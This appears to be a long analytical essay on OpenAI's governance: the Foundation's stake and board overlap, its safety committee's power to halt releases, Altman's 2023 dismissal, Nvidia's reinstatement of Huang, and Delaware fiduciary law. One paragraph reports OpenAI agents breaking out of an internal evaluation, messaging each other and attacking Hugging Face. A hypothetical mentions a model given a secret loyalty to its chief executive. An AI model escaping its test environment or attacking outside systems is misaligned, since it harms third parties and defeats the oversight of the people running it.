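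The 26% figure for the Foundation's investment is almost certainly out of date, although journalists still use it. It describes the position when the recapitalization closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In March 2026 OpenAI completed a funding round of $122 billion that valued it at $852 billion, including the new money. If the Foundation bought no shares in that round, its stake shrank to:

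26% × (852 − 122) / 852 ≈ 22%

A 22% stake would have been worth about $190 billion, which fits the nearly $200 billion that Not For Private Gain (2026) gave in September. Shares issued to employees since then would lower the percentage a little more.

The size of the investment matters for one kind of vote, the removal of directors of the business. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds majority, but without the Foundation's support they can remove no more than a third of the board, currently three of nine, in any twelve months. The Foundation would choose the replacements. Investors could punish directors who gave up too much profit, but they could not take over the board this way.

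If all shares carry equal votes, a removal that the Foundation opposed would also need Microsoft's support. Microsoft held about 27% at the closing. All the other shareholders together held only 47%, which would rise to about 55% after the March round, and both figures are well short of the required two-thirds.

Microsoft has no seat on either board, and none of the decisions listed in the memorandum requires its consent. It did have to agree to the recapitalization, which changed the terms of its investment. Its contracts with OpenAI probably give it more influence than its shares do. They include a license to OpenAI's models and products that runs until 2032 and, unlike the earlier license, covers models built after AGI.

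Altman received no equity in the recapitalization, so he has no shareholder votes to protect his job. He has one of nine votes on the business's board and one of eleven on the Foundation's. Any five of the business's other eight directors can dismiss him.

### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman also serve on both. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment of David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards.

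Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only members of the Foundation's board who don't also sit on the business's board. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined in September 2026. He attends meetings of the business's board as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He also advises the US government's center for testing AI models, where he must recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

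The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI said that a second director would "transition" to that role, which suggested that someone would leave the business's board. Instead, it appointed a newcomer, and all nine directors who sat on both boards kept both seats. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

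OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and the company's commercial success advancing together. The argument has some merit, because a separate Foundation board that met a few times a year might know little about the business and depend on management for what it did know. But directors who have approved the company's sales plan may find it hard to object, on the Foundation's behalf, to the product that plan depends on. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still thinks the deal protects the mission better than the proposals that would have reduced the nonprofit to giving out grants.

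Kolter and Christiano's two votes out of eleven at the Foundation could decide a close dispute. If four of the nine directors of the business wanted to dismiss Altman and the other five, including Altman, did not, the motion would fail. The same four could then raise the matter at the Foundation, where Kolter and Christiano would bring them to six votes out of eleven, enough to remove some of Altman's supporters from the business's board and appoint people who would vote to dismiss him. Before Christiano joined, the four and Kolter would have had five votes out of ten, and a tie would have failed.

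The reverse case is more worrying, because any six directors who sit on both boards have a majority on each and can decide almost anything that either board can decide. They can also choose who joins them. *Wired* reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 gave directors wide powers to appoint and remove one another and to set the size of the board. A majority could act without a formal meeting or prior notice, although Delaware normally requires unanimity for this. The Foundation may have amended these bylaws since. If it has not, six such directors could also remove Kolter and Christiano, but the agreements would require them to fill the Foundation-only seats with two other people.

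The agreements also require most directors of the business to be independent. That requirement seems easy to meet because Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but the business's own board decides which interests compromise a director's independence. Vélez and Vince run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, and Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman own shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the recapitalization.

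Altman has the largest outside interests. *OpenAI Report Card* puts them at more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including some $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy. These holdings give him a personal stake in which suppliers OpenAI chooses. At a company with independent supervisors, they should make such choices without him. A House of Representatives committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to look into his dealings.

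### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, but it oversees how the business develops and deploys models. It can require the business to reduce a model's risks, and it can halt a release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) specifies that the committee can stop a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit its release.

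The business also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. It is unclear which actions this covers. The recapitalization agreements refer to a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not published, and Aguilar and Bracy note that the certificate of incorporation does not define safety and security decisions. Releasing a model that could help someone design a weapon must count as one. Moving computers from safety research to a new product might also count, but Altman could reasonably claim it was an ordinary business decision.

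OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent of management in September 2024. Its members then were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, and Christiano joined two years later. If the others are still on it, the committee has five members, and three can halt a release. To do that, Kolter and Christiano would need the vote of one of the other three, who also sit on the board of the business.

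Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said its questions or requests for data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback.

This testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what it is given. It does not show how the committee would fare against a determined chief executive, because a delay harms the company much less than a cancellation would, and management may not have objected strongly to the two requests. In the published part of the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter did not name the models or give the reasons.

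In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The committee's power over releases did not apply, because the agents were running in an internal evaluation. But the committee also oversees development, so it could have intervened earlier if it had known. OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages in May. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required." After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched the server and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI has not said whether anybody told the committee about these events at the time. It later assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

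Part-time directors can hardly follow the work of thousands of engineers on their own. The memorandum addresses this by letting the Foundation demand staff, models and research from the business free of charge. If the two organizations disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. In September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help it oversee the business, though it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the business "ensures safety." This is an odd description, because the Foundation has a committee that is supposed to check the business's work on safety.

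### Did the attorneys general get enough?

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, defended the outcome by arguing that OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight, while the final plan keeps the nonprofit in control and puts safety first. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar case in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), adding that OpenAI's charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and that the company would stay in California.

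Not For Private Gain agrees that the result was much better than the plan of December 2024, but argues that OpenAI gave up more than it needed to. For example, the duty to put the mission first no longer covers lobbying, where a company's commercial interests could easily conflict with the public's. The nonprofit also doesn't have the right to govern AGI itself, which OpenAI had once promised. Investors can now earn unlimited returns. Under the old caps, if AGI had produced enormous profits, most of them would have gone to the nonprofit.

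The Foundation has shares and a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. At the end of 2025 it valued its shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when caution might be better for the public. The same concern applies to the ordinary shares, because whenever the committee delays an important model, it may reduce the money its own charity has for curing diseases. A conscientious director could feel torn between the two.

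OpenAI's mission statement used to refer to building AI safely and no longer does, a change that some critics consider very important. The nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune that it will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the change matters little because the attorneys general imposed safety duties separately. Fried seems right about the legal effect, provided the attorneys general enforce those duties.

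A promise in OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, has also survived in a weaker form. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The business must now use the Charter as its guide. But the commitment is not in its certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain does not think it legally binds the company. The directors would have to decide that another project was close enough to AGI for the commitment to apply, at great cost to the shareholders whose interests they otherwise weigh.

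Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* raises a simpler objection, that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, goes further, arguing that the leading AI companies all end up resolving conflicts in favor of financial interest, whatever their structure. Kolter's two delays are a small counterexample, since they cost OpenAI something, though probably not much.

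### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried fears the opposite problem, that the directors of a mission-driven organization may have too much power over investors and use it badly. He and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which Gioino (2026) describes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

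When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The board chose its own successors and could override Unilever on some matters. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Seven American states withdrew nearly $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, whose market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months.

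In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the independent directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and most of them lost their own seats when he returned. They argue that in both cases the guardians hurt investors and set back their own cause.

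Fried told Gioino that the 2025 deal does not constrain the Foundation's directors much more than the old structure did. He doesn't expect the present directors to do anything drastic, but an arrangement meant to last for decades has to work with less agreeable successors. He prefers Anthropic's trust because other people can end it, which gives the trustees a reason to compromise. Since the listing, however, the people who can end it are mainly insiders, not the investors he had in mind.

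The comparison has limits. Unilever could defeat the independent board because it owned the business and could sell or license parts of it. OpenAI's Foundation is at the top of its structure, so it has no parent that could sell the company. Unilever's shares also fell for other reasons, including an unpopular attempt to buy a health care business, so the dispute in Israel probably does not explain the whole loss. Fried and Reiter have only three companies to compare, and one of them, Anthropic, has not yet been through a serious conflict.

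Of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo is still on the board. His presence makes Gioino's claim that Altman selected the current board too simple.

The Ben & Jerry's case shows that a legal right to command a company may be worth little if other people can undo the decision afterward. OpenAI's Foundation could order a halt to a model and win in court, but the order could still fail if the researchers left for another company or Microsoft withdrew its support.

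### Companies that foundations own

Far more evidence comes from northern Europe, where many founders have left companies to foundations. The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk is the closest match to OpenAI. Through a holding company, the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drugmaker but has about 77% of the votes.

Companies owned by foundations tend to last. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned Danish companies borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than other Danish companies. About 60% of the foundation-owned companies survived for forty years, compared with about 10% of the others. Some of that gap must come from selection, since founders usually give a foundation a company that is already doing well.

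In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen examined why some of these companies perform better than others. Companies were more profitable when the foundation was more distant from their management, for example because fewer people sat on both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a more distant foundation board behaves like an outside owner, judging the company by its results rather than defending its own decisions. The finding is a correlation among ordinary businesses, but it counts against OpenAI's argument that overlapping boards are an advantage.

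A foundation can also use its power abruptly. In October 2025, a week before OpenAI's recapitalization, Novo Nordisk announced that its chair and six other directors would leave because they disagreed with the foundation about how much of the board to change. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, then became the company's chair. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to a competitor, and the foundation wanted it to act faster. A charity with a minority of the shares can therefore replace most of a huge company's board, but this one acted to improve the business, which didn't require anyone to give up profit for a public mission.

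Survival is also a poor measure of success for OpenAI. Danish foundations usually exist partly to keep a company going, but OpenAI's Charter describes a situation in which the Foundation should want the company to stop competing.

### Musk's lawsuit and the stock market listing

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the charitable mission he had helped fund. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, and the recapitalization stands. The trial made public much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's governance, including Kolter's account of the delays and the list of Altman's investments. Former directors also testified that Altman had misled them.

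OpenAI's next big change is likely to be a stock market listing. On June 8, 2026, the company said it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus but had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A listing would dilute the Foundation's stake again, but it would not affect the Class N rights unless the Foundation agreed to change them.

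OpenAI has not publicly proposed such a change. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than fifty organizations that has asked the SEC to delay the listing or impose conditions until OpenAI explains how the Foundation might use its power. They think investors may not realize that a charity that must put its mission ahead of the share price would choose every director. Not For Private Gain has a different worry and wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive.

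Fried expects the pressure to come from the market. He told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if investors will not pay a good price for shares in a company controlled by a charity. OpenAI could not drop California's terms on its own, because that state's memorandum can end only if both sides consent in writing. The Foundation's board would decide whether to ask, and the nine directors who also run the business have a large majority on it.

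## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had full legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, and no shareholder could replace them for doing so. They dismissed him on a Friday, but by the next Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were giving up their seats.

### Friday, November 17

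The nonprofit's board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work there. Three more directors had left earlier in the year, which made the dismissal possible. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had considered dismissing Altman for at least a year, but had to wait until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam." He needed four of the six votes, his own and those of all three outside directors.

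On November 16, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). OpenAI's bylaws apparently did not require them to tell Altman or Brockman first.

The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," and that this had hindered the board's oversight. The statement gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay in his job. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE (2023) named three senior researchers who were also leaving, including the director of research.

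Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning either. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that a director should have contacted him beforehand and called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

### The weekend

Within a day the directors were discussing Altman's return. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday they also spoke with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. The journalist Drew noted when the deposition became public that this could have made Dario Amodei the head of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the merger and the other directors were more open to it, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

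OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with OpenAI's mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission.

On Sunday D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept a compromise. Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work and that they needed to prepare "plan b." Altman decided that evening to join Microsoft, as he later wrote in a message published in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023).

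The directors then announced that they stood by their decision to dismiss Altman. They replaced Murati, whom they had appointed chief executive, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Murati had refused to put her name to their statement. Her texts also indicate that she had already used her authority as chief executive to rehire Altman, and that D'Angelo knew.

### Monday and Tuesday

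By Monday morning Microsoft had publicly offered Altman and Brockman a new research group of their own and was willing to hire everyone else at OpenAI. Staff sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Field reports more than 750 signatures, or around 97% of the staff, which news reports at the time put at about 770. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

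Even then, the directors still had their legal power. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were a majority. Nobody else could remove them, so those who left had to agree to go, and they got concessions in return.

Under the deal of November 21, Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two outsiders, Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, joined him. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Altman also faced an internal investigation into his conduct. He regained his board seat in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

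### What the review found and the testimony added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and the firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary published by OpenAI, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond.

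OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the same deal that brought Altman back, so if they had found that he had to go, they would have been condemning the deal that gave them their seats.

Testimony in the Musk case told the public much more about the complaint against Altman. Sutskever had written the outside directors a 52-page memo at their request, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal). Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman answered that there had been misunderstandings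 and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

The testimony also makes the review's distinction between trust and safety look less clear. One allegation in the memo was that Altman had misrepresented a company lawyer's opinion about the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. That is a complaint about honesty, but a board can't supervise safety if it can't trust what it is told about safety reviews.

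However, the memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to the lawyer, or to several other people whose experiences he described, and said it "didn't occur" to him. He admitted he had not known whether Altman opposed the safety review. He has reasons to be careful about what he says, since he still owns a stake in OpenAI and believes it is probably paying his lawyers, but these admissions hurt his own case against Altman.

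The biggest surprise was that Murati had supplied much of the directors' evidence and then would not tell her staff that she had. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realize that "she was the wind." In 2023, Murati had looked like a loyal deputy whom the directors had misjudged.

### What each group could threaten

The board could not stop employees from leaving for a competitor, because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Resigning is normally expensive, but Microsoft's offer removed most of the cost. It also solved the coordination problem, because employees could expect to move together and keep working under the same leaders. Even an engineer with no strong feelings about Altman would have had little reason to stay once their colleagues had left.

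Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, nearly three times its value early that year. If Altman returned, employees who planned to sell would probably get their money. If he did not, the buyers might withdraw and the shares might become almost worthless. The letter does not show how many people signed out of loyalty and how many to protect a sale. It is also unclear how many would have left, because nobody had to.

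Investors had no vote on the directors, but they could decline to put in more money. Thrive could call off the share purchase, and future investors might avoid a company whose board could do this again.

Microsoft had the most options. According to Albergotti (2023), it had wired only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment in OpenAI, and much of the rest was to come as cloud computing. Fortune (2023) doubted that OpenAI could survive without further payments. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's computing power for its next models. SemiAnalysis estimated that a single site in Arizona would have more than 75,000 AI chips for OpenAI by mid-2024.

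There is no public evidence that Nadella threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power. Doing so would have hurt Microsoft's own products, which ran on OpenAI's models. A threat to hire OpenAI's staff was more believable. Within 24 hours Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them, and it estimated the cost at nearly $25 billion (The American Bazaar). That is a lot to pay for people whose work it could already use under license, so Microsoft presumably preferred them to stay at OpenAI under Altman.

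McCauley testified that Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been." Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Both could be true, because Nadella had offered jobs to OpenAI's whole staff and so did not need to demand anything.

Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors, although it had no vote. Altman and others asked Nadella about candidates, and he objected to two because of their ties to competitors. He proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. He testified that the board could have ignored him (GeekWire), and it had the legal right to do so.

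### Why the board had no answer

The directors could refuse to resign, but they couldn't make the staff stay. They had no money to match Microsoft's offer and, once Murati changed sides, no chief executive whom the staff would follow. They also didn't publish their evidence. Most of it came from Murati and Sutskever, so publishing it would have exposed the two people whose support they most needed.

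The directors' last resort was to let the company collapse. A charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity can argue that closing a dangerous company serves that purpose, which an ordinary board could hardly tell its investors. Toner's reply to the executives suggests she took the possibility of a collapse seriously, and Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits."

But if OpenAI had collapsed, the researchers would have continued the work at Microsoft, which already had a license to OpenAI's technology, and no charity would have supervised them. The directors would have destroyed the only part of the structure designed to restrain anyone. If Microsoft had not made its offer, some of the staff would have scattered among other companies, and the threat to let OpenAI fail might have been more effective.

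### An indispensable leader or an unprepared board

Many people concluded that no board can remove a leader whom staff and investors consider indispensable. The signatures are strong evidence for this. Altman's lack of a controlling stake did not matter, because the people who valued him could protect his position as votes would have.

Yet boards and investors do sometimes remove such leaders. In 2017 Travis Kalanick, the co-founder of Uber, resigned as chief executive after five large investors demanded it. More than 1,000 employees petitioned for his return, but he did not get the job back. Kalanick had far more votes than Altman ever had at OpenAI. The difference was that Uber's main investors, who would have had to finance a rebellion, wanted him out.

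The other common explanation is that this particular board failed because it was secretive and poorly prepared. WilmerHale's findings support this, as does Sutskever's testimony that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. On the Monday after the dismissal, Nadella complained that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). The directors could have secured a successor who would defend the decision in public, interviewed the people named in the memo, and spoken to Microsoft an hour before the announcement instead of leaving Nadella to guess at their reasons.

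But the secrecy was meant to keep Altman from blocking his removal. Sutskever kept the memo from him because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear." The directors needed all four votes, so Altman could have stopped them by winning over one person. Consulting executives and Microsoft would have given him weeks to try. A board with a larger majority could risk investigating openly.

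The two explanations depend on each other. A prepared board would have had a much better chance, particularly if Murati had stood by what she told it, but it would still have faced a pending share sale and a supplier that wanted Altman. By May 2026 the former directors had described their complaints under oath, and Altman kept his job. That is only weak evidence about 2023, since many of his critics had left by 2026, but it suggests that publishing the memo might not have been enough.

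OpenAI's board is now in a stronger position in one respect, because no single supplier can stop the company on its own, although several could still want the same chief executive. Nadella reportedly refused later requests for billions more after the dismissal shook his confidence, and OpenAI looked elsewhere for money and computing power (The Decoder). It has since also bought computing from CoreWeave, Oracle, Amazon and Google (Storyboard18, *Leaked papers reveal scale of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft*).

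### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

Nvidia went through a similar reversal in November 2026. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned after reports about his personal relationships. Less than two weeks later, the directors unanimously reinstated him (Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

Nvidia staff also campaigned for Jensen Huang. An internal post urging his return drew over 1,600 comments, according to *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* (Lilly, 2026). An open letter had more than 150,000 signatures, and its organizers attributed 7,500 of them to employees (Evertiq, *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nobody could verify the signatures, and even if all 7,500 were real, they came from at most about a fifth of the staff. No rival had offered to hire all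 the employees.

Investors and the US government seem to have mattered more. Nvidia's share price fell sharply after Huang left and rose by about a third on the day he returned. The company has one vote per share and no controlling shareholder, so unhappy investors could eventually have replaced the directors, a power that OpenAI's investors lacked.

On November 17 Nvidia's chair told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Over the following days, President Trump called for Huang's reinstatement. *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Trump also telephoned a board meeting to argue for it. Trump said the directors had asked him for assurance on national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return*). In a statement, Nvidia said it was confident that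 Huang posed no security risk because of "input from senior levels of the United States government". The statement did not name the officials or describe their evidence, and federal investigations were still open.

The case supports the view that some leaders are very hard to remove, because Nvidia's board had an experienced interim chief executive and a reason the public could understand. But the evidence is imperfect. The government's assurance weakened one of the main reasons for keeping Huang out, so the directors could reverse themselves without admitting they had given in to pressure. Nvidia also supplies AI developers rather than competing with them to build the most capable models. A board at Anthropic or OpenAI that dismissed its chief executive today would have to expect calls from the White House as well as from its suppliers.

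### Would the same pressure stop an abusive chief executive?

Employees, investors and Microsoft restored a popular chief executive whose removal threatened their jobs and money. Those motives would not reliably lead them to oppose someone who abused the post. If a chief executive reserved a powerful model for private use while revenue kept growing, investors would have no financial reason to object, and a supplier would keep selling the company chips.

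People also have to know about the abuse. Murati gave Altman a written list of complaints about his management in September 2022, but more than a year later most of the staff had apparently heard no such complaints from her. If OpenAI's directors could miss the launch of a public product, they could more easily miss a project that somebody was trying to hide.

A revolt against a sitting chief executive is also harder to organize. In 2023 Altman was free to negotiate and had help from Nadella and the support of the interim chief executive. His opponents in a future dispute would be using the company's messaging system while he set their pay and could dismiss them. Even Sutskever, a director and co-founder, sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

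Staff can sometimes stop a project they know about. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Investors can also act, as they did against Uber's Travis Kalanick after a series of scandals had made him a liability. Staff and investors would therefore probably resist open abuse that damages the company, but they might do very little about abuse that is secret or profitable. The threat to resign will also lose force if AI systems can do the work of the people who leave.

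## Legal duties, courts and public enforcers

Staff and investors may have little reason to resist an insider whose abuse is secret or profitable. Much of that abuse would still be illegal, but courts rarely act on their own, so the law works only if somebody discovers the abuse and has the right to sue.

### What an insider may not do

The duty of loyalty forbids directors, officers and controlling shareholders from using the company's property for private ends. A chief executive breaches this duty by using the company's chips to train a model for a friend's election campaign, or by having engineers give a commercial model a secret loyalty to him. Directors also may not knowingly have the company break the law, even if doing so would be profitable.

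Insiders may do business with their own company if the terms are fair. For example, a founder who controls an AI lab and also owns a startup may have the lab rent chips to the startup at the market price. If the market price is $3 per chip per hour and the startup pays only $2, the lab loses $36 million on 50,000 chips in a 30-day month.

These duties protect only the company and its shareholders. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder with a diversified portfolio, argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage its products did to the wider economy, and so to his other investments. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that company. A founder who keeps a dangerous model in-house and uses it only for the company's business may therefore breach no duty of loyalty.

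### How a court judges an order to move chips

Suppose a chief executive moves half of a lab's chips from serving customers to a long-shot research project that the lab owns, and the project fails, costing $5 billion. If a shareholder sued, a court would almost certainly apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that the people who made a decision were informed, acted in good faith and believed it was best for the company. Unless the shareholder rebutted that presumption, the judge would not consider whether the decision was wise. The rule would probably protect most of Zuckerberg's spending on the metaverse.

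If the chief executive also controls the lab's votes and sends the chips to his own venture, he is on both sides of the deal. A Delaware court would traditionally make him prove that the deal was entirely fair. It would examine the price and the process, including who set the terms and what the other directors knew. Musk won the SolarCity case under this standard despite a flawed process, because the price was fair.

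In both examples the company suffers the loss, so the claim belongs to the company and its board normally decides whether to sue. A derivative suit lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf. The shareholder must first ask the board to act, or show that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. Any damages go to the company, so a founder who owns 40% of it indirectly recovers 40% of what he pays.

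Controlling shareholders also owe a limited duty when they vote. Edward Lampert, who controlled the retailer Sears Hometown, removed two directors in 2019 and changed the bylaws to obstruct a plan to liquidate much of the business. The Court of Chancery held in 2024 that a controller who votes in this way must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. But it found that Lampert had acted in good faith, so the removals stood. By the same reasoning, Zuckerberg could probably replace Meta's directors over an honest disagreement about AI, but not to cover up a theft.

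### The Tesla pay case

In 2018 Tesla's board and a majority of its disinterested shareholders approved a pay plan for Musk with twelve sets of options, each for 1% of the company's shares. He had met all the plan's targets by early 2023 (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*). Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, had meanwhile brought a derivative suit.

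The Court of Chancery ruled for Tornetta in January 2024. It held that Musk controlled Tesla, even though he had only about 22% of the votes, and that he had not proved his pay plan was fair. The court ordered the cancellation of the plan, which was initially valued at around $56 billion (O'Connell, 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*).

On December 19, 2025, Delaware's supreme court restored Musk's options. The justices had "varying views" on whether he had done anything wrong, but agreed that canceling the plan was the wrong remedy because it would have left him unpaid for six years of work. They awarded one dollar in damages. They did not decide whether the plan was fair, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* estimates that the restored options were worth more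 than $100 billion.

Delaware's courts applied their strictest standard to an insider who held far less than half the votes. For nearly two years he seemed likely to lose stock options worth a fortune, but he kept them. The case concerned only his pay, so losing it would not have reduced his command of Tesla's staff or chips.

By then Musk had moved Tesla's incorporation from Delaware to Texas, after the 2024 ruling, and other companies followed Tesla out of Delaware (O'Kane, 2025, *Elon Musk’s $56B Tesla pay package restored by Delaware Supreme Court*). The crypto exchange Coinbase chose Texas, and the file-storage company Dropbox chose Nevada.

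### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Delaware responded with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), enacted on March 25, 2025. Many people saw it as an attempt to win back companies that were thinking of leaving, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

Before SB 21, a controlling shareholder who wanted to avoid fairness review needed two approvals, one from a committee of independent directors and one from a majority of the other shareholders. Now either approval is enough for most deals (Neff, Gerber and colleagues, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*). The main exception is a deal in which the controller buys out the other shareholders, which still needs both. A controller with neither approval can still defend a deal by proving it was fair. *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted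 Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) calls this the "fairness fallback".

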